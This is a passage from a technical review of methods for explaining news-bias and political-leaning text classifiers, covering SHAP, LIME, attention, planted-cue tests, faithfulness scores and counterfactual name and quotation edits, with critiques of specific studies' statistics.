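where S runs over every possible set of the other words, |S| is the number of words in the set, and f(S) is the output when only those words are present. The formula gives the word's average effect over all the orders in which someone could add the words to an empty text. A sentence of 30 words has more than a billion subsets, so SHAP software estimates the scores from a sample.

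An invented classifier that detects biased wording shows what happens when words interact. It reads the phrase "regime media":

| Words present | Probability of "biased" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| "regime" only | 0.30 |
| "media" only | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.80 |

"Regime" raises the probability by 0.20 if it comes first and by 0.70 if "media" is already there, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. "Media" adds nothing if it comes first and 0.50 if it follows "regime", so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.70, the difference in probability between the empty text and the full phrase.

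Another classifier could give 0.55 for "regime" alone and 0.35 for "media" alone, with the other two outputs unchanged. Its Shapley values would also be 0.45 and 0.25. SHAP scores therefore don't distinguish the first classifier, which responds mainly to the combination, from the second, which adds the separate effects of the two words.

LIME's scores for the first classifier depend on how it weights the four versions of the text. If it weights them equally, the scores are again 0.45 and 0.25. If it gives the empty text almost no weight, they approach 0.70 and 0.50. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) describes a version of SHAP that uses the only weighting for which LIME's formula gives exact Shapley values.

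### Two verdicts on the same classifiers

Both news-bias classifiers label single sentences as biased or unbiased, and both were trained on BABE, a dataset of about 4,100 expert-labeled news sentences. *To Bias or Not to Bias* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2025) introduces bias-detector, an ordinary RoBERTa fine-tuned on BABE, and compares it with DA-RoBERTa, from *A Domain-adaptive Pre-training Approach for Language Bias Detection in News* (Krieger and Spinde, 2022). DA-RoBERTa was trained on 180,000 pairs of biased and neutral sentences from Wikipedia before it was trained on BABE. Bias-detector had an average F1 of 92.6, and DA-RoBERTa had 83.6.

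Ghosh and colleagues displayed the attention of DA-RoBERTa and bias-detector on two sentences. The first praised a political action with words such as "success" and "greatest achievements". DA-RoBERTa missed the bias and, in the researchers' reading, did not attend to the words that expressed it. The second sentence said it was no surprise that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of Congress, had embraced the term "Democratic socialism". Experts had labelled it "unbiased", but DA-RoBERTa flagged it as biased, which the researchers attributed to too much attention to "Democratic socialism". Bias-detector classified it correctly and attended more to "has embraced". The researchers concluded that bias-detector relies on context and avoids "lexical bias triggers".

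Seven months later, *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) applied SHAP to the same two models, using BABE's test sentences. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| | bias-detector | DA-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 1,000 sentences | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| Biased sentences found, out of 559 | 448 | 394 |
| Neutral sentences wrongly flagged, out of 441 | 37 | 12 |
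| Average probability of "biased" for those false positives | 0.796 | 0.673 |
| Average size of a word's SHAP score in those false positives | 0.0354 | 0.0215 |

Words had larger SHAP scores in bias-detector's false positives than in the biased sentences it correctly flagged. DA-RoBERTa showed the opposite pattern. Ghosh also sorted each model's 100 highest-scoring words into categories. For bias-detector, evaluative language dominated both the correct detections and the false positives. For DA-RoBERTa, it dominated the correct detections, while the false positives depended more on function words and words about time. Ghosh concluded that bias-detector tends to treat evaluative language as sufficient evidence of bias, while DA-RoBERTa's predictions depend more on how that language is framed and quoted.

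In the attention study, DA-RoBERTa reacted to trigger words and bias-detector used context. The SHAP study found the reverse.

The false-positive rates that Ghosh reports, 15.6% and 5.7%, are too high because they are calculated from only the sentences selected for SHAP (37 of 237 and 12 of 212). For each model, that selection included all the false positives but only 100 correct detections and 100 correctly cleared sentences. Among all 441 neutral test sentences, the rates are 8.4% and 2.7%. Ghosh supports the difference with a significance test (p = 0.017), but that test compares errors of all kinds, and bias-detector made fewer errors overall. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 37 and 12 false positives on the same 441 sentences.

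### Why the conclusions conflict

The simplest explanation is the choice of sentences. Bias-detector was right and DA-RoBERTa wrong on both sentences in the attention study. Ghosh's later test results imply that the test data contained 83 such sentences, and 54 on which only DA-RoBERTa was right. Attention visualizations for two of those 54 might have supported the opposite conclusion. The same attention can also be interpreted in different ways. If bias-detector had wrongly flagged the sentence about Ocasio-Cortez, its attention to "embraced" could have been interpreted as an overreaction to a loaded verb.

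The first study probably also scored Bias-detector on many sentences from its training data. Ghosh and colleagues write that they fine-tuned it on the "full BABE dataset" and evaluated it with five-fold cross-validation. This normally means training a new model for each fifth of the data, using only the other four fifths. If they instead ran the finished model on each fifth, most of the test sentences had been in its training data.

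The published numbers fit this second possibility. Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, divides BABE into 3,121 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences. Its *bias detector* page reports 92.0% accuracy on the entire dataset. The model Ghosh later tested got 852 of the 1,000 test sentences right. If the 92.0% figure describes that same model, it must have been right on about 94% of the training sentences. A separate reproduction on Hugging Face, *roberta-babe-baseline*, is the same kind of model trained on 80% of BABE at a time. Its average F1 was 85.7, far below 92.6 and close to the 85.2 that bias-detector scored in the SHAP study.

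DA-RoBERTa's F1 barely changed between the studies, from 83.6 to 82.3, while Bias-detector's lead over it shrank from nine points to about three. The overlap also weakens the evidence from the attention pictures, because about three quarters of BABE's sentences are in the training portion. Bias-detector may have trained on the Ocasio-Cortez sentence and its correct label, in which case classifying it correctly would be weak evidence that the model uses context.

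The two studies also measured different things, and both sets of measurements could be accurate. DA-RoBERTa may have given "Democratic socialism" a large attention weight without the phrase raising the probability of "biased" much. The attention study focused on politically charged terms, whereas the SHAP study mostly found evaluative words such as "bloated" and "dubious". A classifier could handle the first kind well and overreact to the second. The SHAP results give little sign that political terms mislead DA-RoBERTa. In its false positives, "claims" had an average score of 0.206 and "abortion" only 0.019, though averages from 12 sentences are unreliable.

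Some of the difference in false positives may come from how readily each model flags a sentence. Bias-detector flagged 485 of the 1,000 test sentences and DA-RoBERTa flagged 406, so bias-detector would be expected to catch more biased sentences and wrongly flag more unbiased ones. A fairer comparison would raise bias-detector's cutoff until it also flagged 406. If it still had many more false positives, the way it uses the words in a sentence would be a more likely cause. Ghosh doesn't report this comparison.

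The SHAP study therefore has much better evidence that bias-detector wrongly flags more neutral sentences, but its explanation of why is less well supported. The attention study's claim that bias-detector relies more on context has almost no support.

### What SHAP leaves out of the false positives

Ghosh interprets the large scores in bias-detector's false positives as strong but misleading evidence. They could also reflect conflicting evidence, because their average size ignores whether each score is positive or negative. Suppose two words score +0.6 and −0.3 in one sentence and +0.2 and +0.1 in another. Both pairs raise the probability by 0.3, but the average size is 0.45 in the first sentence and 0.15 in the second. Short sentences can also have larger averages because fewer words share the total.

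The highest-scoring words in these false positives suggest that conflict contributes to the errors. "Illegal" raised the probability of "biased" by an average of 0.140, but "said", "Tuesday" and "could" lowered it by 0.130, 0.113 and 0.109. Ghosh reports in the appendix that function words and words about time dominate the false positives, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim about evaluative language.

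Ghosh suggests that the model flagged these sentences because of interactions or context that SHAP's word scores can't capture. This is plausible, but the negative scores alone don't establish it. SHAP scores for a sentence always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, so other words may have outweighed "said" and "Tuesday". SHAP includes interactions in the scores but divides them among the words involved, as with "regime media", so the scores don't show which words acted together.

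The word "illegal" is better evidence of interaction. Its average score was 0.349 in correctly flagged sentences and 0.140 in false positives, so its effect seems to depend on the surrounding words. This also counts against the idea that a loaded word is enough for bias-detector to flag a sentence in any context.

An extension of SHAP gives separate scores to pairs of words. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes this extension as a way to measure local interactions. The joint effect is 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.50 for the first "regime media" classifier and 0 for the second, so this method would distinguish them. But a sentence of 30 words has 435 pairs, and an argument may depend on more than two words.

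### Planting a cue and looking for it

Researchers rarely know which words a classifier relies on, so they can't easily check an attribution score. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) got around this by inserting invented tokens into copies of film reviews and Wikipedia comments in the training data, and letting those tokens alone determine the label. In the simplest version, the cue was a single token. In a second, the token counted only if another invented token was also present, and in a third, the order of two tokens decided the label.

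They confirmed that the classifiers had learned the cues. On new texts whose label depended only on the planted tokens, BERT was at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were right half the time. A good attribution method should therefore rank the planted tokens at the top. The table shows the share of planted tokens in IMDB film reviews that each method ranked first for single-token cues, or in the top two for the others. The results for integrated gradients and LIME use one of the better settings for each method. "Gradient length" is the length of the gradient vector, not multiplied by the input.

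| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | Recurrent network, single token | Recurrent network, token in context | Recurrent network, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
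| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Gradient length was clearly the best method for BERT but among the worst for two-token cues in the recurrent network. It also has no sign, so it could show that a political classifier relies on "taxpayer" but not which side the word favors. All the methods found single-token cues in the recurrent network, but none did nearly as well with two-token cues, so a method that passes an easy test can still miss a cue that involves context.

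A method's settings mattered as much as the choice of method. For the single-token cue in BERT, integrated gradients scored 0.99 with the mask token as the baseline, 0.59 with all zeros, and 0.28 with the padding token. A heatmap labeled only "integrated gradients" therefore omits the baseline, which readers need to interpret it.

Bastings and colleagues didn't test SHAP, so these results can't establish how far to trust the study of the news-bias classifiers. The cues they used were also unusually clear, and few classifiers depend on a cue as completely as the ones they tested.

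Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more realistic cue in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They trained GPT-2 on short extracts from film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. Although the names occurred in only about 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the "negative" actor into positive reviews cut accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "positive" actor into negative reviews cut it from 70% to 33%. A politician's name that appears mainly in one outlet's articles could plausibly have a similar effect, even if it is rare.

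Eshuijs and colleagues then checked how well attribution scores separated the "negative" actor's name from random names. LIME did better than integrated gradients. A new method, Head-based Token Attribution, matched LIME on one measure and did better on another. It selects the attention heads that push the output strongly toward a label and multiplies their attention weights by how much each token's vector favors that label. It runs the model once, compared with 3,000 times for LIME. Attention was useful here because the method also accounted for the information the heads passed on. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that the method can still credit the wrong word if a token such as the final full stop has collected information from the rest of the text.

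Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, also altered datasets so that the true attributions were known, and found deficiencies in both gradient-based maps and attention. They recommend testing any new attribution method this way before using it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that human markings alone can't provide such a ground truth.

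### Disagreement and unreliable faithfulness scores

Attribution methods often disagree about real texts, where the true cues are unknown. Bastings and colleagues compared several methods on a film review classified by a BERT model. Gradient length gave "eastwood" the highest score of any token, gradient-times-input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in between. A developer who suspected that the model relied on people's names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) applies five methods from different families to a single classifier to expose such disagreements.

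A common way to compare methods is to hide words according to their scores and measure how much the output changes. In these tests on text classifiers, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* found that SHAP and a similar method did best, followed by gradient-based methods, and that attention alone was notably weaker. This is consistent with the 2019 experiments, in which gradients usually identified the decisive parts of a text sooner than attention. A method that combined the classification token's attention with gradients performed about as well as SHAP.

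However, faithfulness tests can be misleading. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, then measures how close the model's output stays to the original. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more words, so it does better even if it ranks them poorly. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and received a higher faithfulness score (0.132) than integrated gradients, which kept 18 words (0.089).

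Huang and Chan corrected the problem by rescaling the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of words. The table gives averages for two language models over three classification tasks and two text-generation tasks, with higher values being better.

| Method | Keeping high-scoring words | Removing high-scoring words |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.427 and 0.365 | 0.779 and 0.499 |
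| Attention in the last layer | 0.493 and 0.461 | 0.768 and 0.507 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 and 0.458 | 0.864 and 0.499 |

When the test kept high-scoring words, attention did about as well as integrated gradients, and both beat random scores. When the test removed those words instead, attention did no better than random on one model and barely better on the other. Integrated gradients had a clear advantage on only one model. Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average on the removal test for both models, but no method was consistently best on the test that kept words.

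Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan aren't sure whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, it is a problem for political heatmaps, which emphasize a few darkly shaded words.

The sign of a SHAP score may be even less reliable than its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a model with the measured effects of altering those features. The sizes of the scores and effects had a correlation of about 0.26, but their signs were essentially unrelated. The study tested internal features rather than words, so it doesn't show that the score for "said" has the wrong sign in bias-detector, but it does suggest checking the sign before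 basing an explanation on it.

### Explanations longer than a word

Scoring whole phrases keeps their words together. In *An Integrated Approach for Political Bias Prediction and Explanation*, Devatine, Muller and Braud (2023) adapted LIME to discourse segments, short stretches of text that each serve one purpose in an argument, such as stating a claim or giving a reason. LIME then removes and scores a segment like "it's just part of the Earth's natural climate patterns" as a unit.

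They tested this on a recurrent network that classified articles from Baly and colleagues' AllSides collection as left, center or right. It correctly classified 54.4% of articles from outlets it hadn't seen in training. Long articles are difficult for ordinary LIME because every additional word doubles the number of possible deletions. An average article in this collection has more than 1,200 tokens but only 58 segments, so a sample of segment deletions covers more of the possibilities than a sample of word deletions.

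Devatine and colleagues measured faithfulness by masking more and more of the highest-scoring items in 100 articles and recording how well the classifier performed. A lower figure means masking reduced performance more.

| What LIME scored | Performance under masking |
|---|---|
| Random scores, for comparison | 47.45 |
| All words | 45.78 |
| Discourse segments | 38.80 |
| Sentences | 37.90 |
| Words within the most important segments | 36.40 |
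| Names of people, places and organizations | 35.25 |

Ordinary LIME on words was hardly better than random, which is a reason for caution when using it on full-length articles. Segments and sentences did much better. The comparison is rough, though, because masking a tenth of the segments can remove far more text than masking a tenth of the important words. Huang and Chan corrected a similar problem.

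The result for names is striking because they usually make up a small part of an article. The most influential names included Barack Obama for the left, Donald Trump for the center and Steve Scalise, a Republican congressman, for the right. The researchers had trained the network to make the outlet harder to identify, but the network apparently still relied heavily on who was in the news.

Segments are easier to understand than isolated words, but they can be just as ambiguous. One segment that strongly indicated the political center cited the American Psychiatric Association as saying that not all transgender people experience gender dysphoria. The classifier might have responded to the topic, the appeal to a professional body or the measured wording. Hiding the whole segment removes all three at once, so it can't show which one mattered.

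## Tests that change the text

To find out what the classifier used in the segment about gender dysphoria, a researcher could replace "American Psychiatric Association" with the name of a campaign group and leave the rest of the article unchanged. If the label changed, the appeal to a professional body probably mattered, because the topic and most of the wording stayed the same. Changing one feature of a text in this way is called a counterfactual edit.

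A dark word in a heatmap only suggests that the classifier used the word. Researchers can test this by editing the word and comparing the classifier's outputs for the two texts. Editing also lets them compare two specific alternatives, such as two politicians' names, in a sentence that still makes sense, whereas LIME and SHAP hide words in random combinations.

### What makes an edit a fair test

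*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language classifiers by their behavior. A tester writes simple sentences with obvious labels, edits text in ways that should not change the output, and edits text in ways that should move the output in a known direction.

One of their tests shows why an edit needs a control. They added random web addresses and user handles to tweets about airlines and ran five sentiment classifiers on them. This changed the predicted sentiment of 7.4% of tweets in the most stable classifier and 24.8% in the least stable. Suppose that adding a politician's name changes 20% of labels. In the first classifier, most of that would be the effect of the name. In the second, the name would have done no more than random characters do. A fair test therefore makes a meaningless edit of the same size in the same place and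 subtracts:

effect of the cue = share of labels changed by the cue − share changed by the control

The edit must also leave the true label unchanged, or the tester must know how the label should change. *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models* (2022) describes an edit of each kind. One swaps Democrats and Republicans in true statements, which should make them false. The other removes adverbs such as "absolutely" from false statements, which should leave them false. With a bias classifier, removing "absolutely" could change the true label, because loaded wording is itself a form of bias.

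Swapping politicians' names is just as risky with an ideology classifier, because replacing Obama with Trump in a sentence of praise changes where many readers would place the author politically. Chatterjee estimated that going from fairly cool to fairly warm coverage of Trump (the 25th to the 75th percentile) moved the experts' labels 0.135 of a category to the right, although the margin of error just includes zero. A classifier whose score changes slightly after a name swap may be reproducing its labels correctly.

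Party names raise the same problem. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave four language models 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and asked whether each was positive, negative or neutral. They showed every statement without a party name and with each of four names. Naming the far-right FPÖ made a "negative" label 17.2 percentage points more likely. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, the FPÖ's name had also made human coders more negative, and the Greens' name had made them more positive. This may be reasonable, because some statements are vague, such as one promising "a modern and objective immigration policy", and the party's name is a clue to what they mean. The human coders are therefore a useful standard for the language models. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers fitted the same statistical model to both groups,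 the Greens' name made a "positive" label 22 points more likely among people and about 46 points more likely among language models, which is harder to defend as sensible use of context.

### Stock phrases from news outlets

In *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025) tested whether classifiers of political leaning rely on phrases that identify the outlet. They used 27,327 articles from Baly and colleagues' collection, in which nearly every article's label matches its outlet's rating. They split the articles at random, so the test articles came from the same outlets as the training articles.

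To find the phrases, the researchers trained a separate network to predict each article's outlet, using the 24 outlets with at least 100 articles. It was right 84% of the time. For each article, they scored the sentences with gradient-times-input, removed the highest-scoring one, and repeated this until the network gave the correct outlet a probability below 10%. They then sorted similar sentences from each outlet into about 18 groups.

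Some groups contained a single repeated sentence, such as "You can unsubscribe at any time" in Politico. Some shared a template, such as NPR's "Update at" followed by a time. Others shared only a stylistic habit, such as double dashes at Fox News. Writing "Mr." was typical of both the left-rated New York Times and the right-rated Washington Times, so it narrows down the outlet without indicating a political side. Developers could delete the repeated sentences fairly easily, but Chun and colleagues argue that nobody could remove every stylistic habit.

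They then trained six classifiers to predict whether an article was left, center or right, and ran two tests on each. In the first, they froze the classifier up to the vector that represents the whole article and trained a new last layer to predict the outlet from that vector. In the second, they put a sentence typical of one outlet at the start of articles with a different political leaning and recorded how often the predicted leaning flipped. The last three columns show the flip rates for repeated and template sentences from three of the nine outlets they used.

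| Classifier | Accuracy on leaning | Accuracy on outlet, frozen | Flips, Politico (left) | Flips, The Hill (center) | Flips, Townhall (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Hierarchical attention network | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Graph network | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Transformer over sentences | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
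| BERT | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.71 |

The frozen vectors clearly contain a lot of information about the outlet. If they contained only the political leaning, and the outlets on each side had equal numbers of articles, the new layer could identify the outlet correctly only about 13% of the time. Chun and colleagues infer that the classifiers use this information to predict leaning, but that doesn't follow. Suppose an article's vector has two numbers, one for economic position and one for the outlet, and the original last layer multiplies the second by zero. A new layer could predict the outlet perfectly from the second number, even though that number has no effect on the original classifier's label.

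The information could also come from pretraining. The graph network and the transformer over sentences both start from sentence vectors produced by a RoBERTa model that was not fine-tuned for this task. Running the frozen test before and after training on political labels would show how much the labels contributed, but Chun and colleagues report only the result after training.

### What the inserted sentences show

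Flips in the classifier's output are much better evidence that it uses a concept, because the article stays the same and only the added sentence can change the output. Chun and colleagues report average flip rates of 62% for BERT, 57% for RoBERTa, 53% for the graph network and nearly 37% for the others.

These averages overestimate the effect of a typical phrase because they include only the most effective half of the repeated and template sentences, and the most effective 5% of the sentences chosen for their style. For The Hill, that 5% is nine sentences out of 180, and they flipped BERT's classification of essentially every article. The sentences chosen for their style also came from ordinary reporting, so some may express a political position as well as a punctuation habit, and selecting the most effective sentences would favor those. The repeated sentences are cleaner evidence, since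 an offer to unsubscribe has no political content.

Chun and colleagues didn't insert a neutral sentence as a control. Any new opening might disturb a classifier, especially since BERT and RoBERTa read only the first 512 tokens. It also displaces the original opening, which can itself be a cue, like the city names that start most USA Today articles. Still, the differences between outlets provide a rough control. The Hill's stock sentences flipped only 18% of articles in BERT and 12% in RoBERTa, while Politico's flipped 72% and 83%. If any added sentence had a large effect, The Hill's should have had one too. A general drift toward "left" can't explain the gap either, because Townhall's sentences, though there were only three, produced high flip rates toward the other side.

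The size of the effect also seems to depend on how often the classifier saw the phrase. One of Politico's stock sentences appeared in about 250 articles, compared with about 50 for one from The Hill. That would make sense if the classifiers had learned the phrases from the training data. A neutral sentence of the same length would still be worth adding, to show how much of the 18% is due to The Hill.

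*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem. The study gave twelve language models pairs of news stories that differed only in the outlet name and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. Both versions named an outlet, so the edit added nothing that the comparison text lacked. Several models strongly and consistently preferred certain outlets, and telling them to ignore the source mostly didn't help. The models chose between stories rather than classifying their ideology, but the same pairs would work for a classifier.

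### A classifier designed to ignore the outlet

Chun and colleagues also built a classifier, RatAA, that selects 40% of an article's sentences and predicts the leaning from those alone. During training, a second network predicts the outlet, and the selector learns to favor sentences that help predict the leaning but not the outlet.

Stock sentences flipped 2% to 6% of RatAA's predictions, and sentences chosen for their style flipped 11% to 18%. The average across all columns is just under 10%, compared with about 35% for the hierarchical attention network, on which RatAA is based. An older method, which penalizes a classifier for making the outlet recognizable but doesn't select sentences, also averages about 35%. The older method reduced flips toward "left", but sentences from center-rated outlets still flipped up to 91% of its predictions.

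RatAA's accuracy on political leaning was 67.6%, about 15 points below the hierarchical attention network's. A version with an extra penalty for recognizable outlets scored 63%. Low flip rates mean little without accuracy figures, because a classifier that labeled every article "right" would never change its label and would still be correct on about 40% of this collection.

It is unclear whether the lower accuracy is a real drawback. Chun and colleagues attribute the older classifiers' high scores to their reliance on outlet cues, in which case RatAA may have lost little of value. But they concede that some of these cues may also contain relevant political information, and RatAA is trained to remove those too. Results on the test articles can't settle this because recognizing their outlets still helps a classifier. RatAA also still represents the outlet. A new layer trained on its frozen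 vectors identified the correct outlet 45% of the time, or 40% with the extra penalty.

### Swapped names and groups

In *Beyond the Surface*, Wessel and Horych (2024) tested a RoBERTa model trained on BABE, the dataset behind the two news-bias classifiers that attention and SHAP had ranked differently. They first applied LIME to BABE's biased sentences and averaged each word's scores across the sentences where it ranked in the top five. This gave a list of 4,237 tokens with scores from −0.377 to 0.776. The highest-scoring words, such as "Bizarrely", "Lefty" and "heartlessness", occurred only once in the dataset.

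Wessel and Horych worry that the classifier relies too much on rare, emotional words, though they call this result only suggestive. The list of words with the highest average scores is equally compatible with a good classifier and a bad one. Averaging alone would tend to put rare words at the top. If a word's scores vary by about 0.2 from sentence to sentence, the average over 25 sentences varies by only 0.04, so extreme averages will mostly belong to words scored only once. The words are also reasonable evidence of bias. *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (Spinde, Plank and colleagues, 2022) describes asking annotators to judge bias in word choice, and a reporter who writes "bizarrely" is probably showing some.

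Wessel and Horych removed the names of people, places and organizations from test sentences, and the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.79. They interpret this as moderate dependence on names. But they didn't test removing an equal number of other words, which might have lowered the score just as much.

Their next test used template sentences with a blank for a name or group, such as "[Politician] is a complete disaster for our nation" (biased) and "[Politician] held a press conference yesterday to discuss recent policies" (neutral). Filling the blanks with words from 21 groups gave 1,900 sentences. Since every group in a category uses the same templates, a classifier that ignored the names would score the same on each group. Instead, F1 was 0.97 for conservative politicians, 0.91 for liberals and 0.89 for socialists. The order changed when general words for political groups replaced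 the names, with F1 at 0.80 for the right, 0.88 for the center and 0.91 for the left.

The classifier's output therefore depends on who the sentence is about. But each category has only four templates, so one awkward sentence can shift a score considerably. The F1 scores also don't show whether the classifier missed insults to conservatives or wrongly flagged neutral sentences about them.

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, ran a much larger name swap. They put 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news and asked seven language models, in six languages, about the sentiment toward the person. They had excluded sentences in which a swap would create a falsehood, such as one that mentions "US President Donald Trump". They measured inconsistency as

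IC = (1/m) Σᵢ H(Yᵢ)

where m is the number of sentences, Yᵢ is the set of labels that sentence i receives with all the different names, and H is entropy. If every name gets the same label, H is 0. If half the names get "positive" and half get "neutral", H is 1 when measured in bits. Inconsistency appeared in all 42 combinations of model and language, and the models generally gave more positive labels to politicians on the left and in the center than to those on the right.

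Elbouanani and colleagues also gave each politician a fictional counterpart with a name suited to the same gender, birth year and country. The fictional names caused less inconsistency in most cases, so the models evidently used what they had learned about the politicians and didn't react only to the sound or spelling of names. The fictional names still caused some inconsistency, which suggests that part of the effect comes simply from changing the name. Wessel and Horych's templates can't separate these two effects.

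### Biased statements in quotation marks

For their most informative test, Wessel and Horych took 50 biased and 50 neutral statements and quoted each one in a new sentence. For example, "Men are naturally better at math than women" became "Some say 'men are naturally better at math than women.'" They counted all the new sentences as neutral, because reporters often quote opinions they don't share. The classifier was 48% accurate on the sentences that quoted a biased statement. The table shows how many sentences the classifier flagged as biased, calculated from the published accuracies.

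| Statement | On its own | Inside a quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 41 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Neutral | 4 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

Presenting a loaded claim as a quotation changes who makes the claim but keeps the loaded words the same. A classifier that has learned to detect a reporter's bias should respond to that change, whereas one that has only learned which words are loaded wouldn't be expected to. A list of important words can't show which of these the classifier has learned, because the list could look sensible with or without the quotation.

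Quoting the biased statements reduced the number that the classifier flagged from 41 to 26. If it had ignored the quotations completely, it would still have flagged 41 and been only 18% accurate on the quoted statements. Wessel and Horych's conclusion that the classifier fails to recognize the change of context is therefore a little too strong.

That effect might still come from a simple cue. Ghosh found that "said" lowered the probability of "biased" in a similar classifier's false positives, and "some say" could work the same way here by adding neutral-sounding words. A better test would also include sentences where the reporter quotes something mild and then adds an insult, such as "Critics argue that the reform is 'too slow', and they are hopeless fools." A classifier that lowers its bias score for "critics argue" would tend to miss the bias, while one that tracks who is speaking should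 find it. CheckList contains a similar test for sentiment, with sentences like "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional." The five classifiers it tested got between 30% and 68% of these wrong.

The neutral label for the quotations is open to dispute. *In Plain Sight* (2019) reports that 48.7% of the bias that comes from the choice of information in news articles was inside quotations, because outlets can select quotes that express their own opinions. The sentence "It is often said 'deaf people are not good at following instructions'" names no speaker and gives no reply to the claim, and many readers would call it biased. Wessel and Horych acknowledge that sentences with quotations can be biased.

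Their own templates also suggest this. They count "Studies suggest a higher likelihood of criminal behavior among individuals from [Origin]" as biased, but "It is claimed 'immigrants often bring crime to our cities'" as neutral. Both attribute a prejudice to someone unnamed. The classifier scored 0.98 on the category that includes the first sentence, and a classifier that labels that sentence correctly could easily flag the second for the same reason. Even BABE's trained annotators agreed with each other only moderately (0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The 48% figure is hard to interpret until such annotators have judged the quoting sentences.

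More recent language models seem to have a related difficulty. *BAIT* (2026) tests whether they can find passages in news that trigger particular biases in readers, such as accepting a claim because an authority made it. Among the passages that models marked for this bias but annotators did not, 59% contained a word for an authority, compared with 26% of random passages of the same length. In one case, the article cited an agency only as the source of a fact. The models apparently responded to the mention of an authority regardless of how the article used it.

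### Cues that nobody tested

Edits can produce unnatural texts, just as deleting words can. For example, a Fox News article that opens with "View all New York Times letters" contains cues for two outlets. The insertion test shows that a stock phrase can be enough to change a label, but not how many labels on unedited articles depend on one, since most articles may not contain any. Deleting the phrases from articles where they naturally occur would test this more directly.

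Chatterjee avoids unnatural texts by comparing existing articles and adjusting for their topics. This gives a causal answer only if nothing else affects both the tone and the label. Outlet style could easily affect both. If one right-rated outlet is warm toward Trump and also has a recognizable way of writing, the estimate for a classifier could combine the effects of tone and style.

A more basic limitation is that an edit tests only the cue that someone chose to change. *FrenchNews-7* (2026) reports that a classifier that sorts French news by topic made the same predictions when words identifying the publisher were hidden. But only four tokens in 199 articles matched the list of words to hide, so the result is weak evidence, as the paper acknowledges. The classifier could still have recognized publishers by their writing style, which the list didn't cover.

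Chun and colleagues reduced this problem by using a network to find the phrases, including cues like "Mr." that a person might not have thought of. But the network searched only for signs of the outlet, so it might miss a party slogan that several outlets repeat. A classifier could pass every test with outlet phrases and still label an article "right" because it contains "tax relief".

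## What balanced and narrow training data change

A researcher can test whether a classifier relies on the phrase "tax relief" by replacing it in an article, but this doesn't show what made the classifier learn the phrase. To study that, the researcher has to change the training data, retrain the classifier and compare the results. The obvious change is to balance the data, but researchers use "balance" to mean several different things.

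### Equal classes can leave a perfect cue

Balanced data often means only that each label has the same number of texts. It can also mean that every topic has the same mix of labels, so that the topic of immigration, for example, doesn't predict a right-leaning label. Balancing the sources would require equal numbers of left and right texts from every outlet or author, which is rarely possible with news because most outlets lean consistently one way. The strictest kind of balance applies to a particular cue, such as a party's name, which would have to occur equally often under each label.

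The term "narrow" is just as ambiguous, since a narrow dataset may cover only economics, come from a handful of outlets or authors, or represent one political side. Data can also be balanced in one respect and narrow in another. If 5,000 left articles all come from one newspaper and 5,000 right articles from another, the classes are equal in size, but a classifier only has to distinguish the two newspapers.

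In this invented example, every left text in the original data names the Greens and no right text does:

| Training data | Left texts that name the Greens | Left texts that don't | Right texts that name the Greens | Right texts that don't | Accuracy of checking only for the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 100% |
| Equal classes | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 100% |
| Equal classes and equal use of the name | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 50% |

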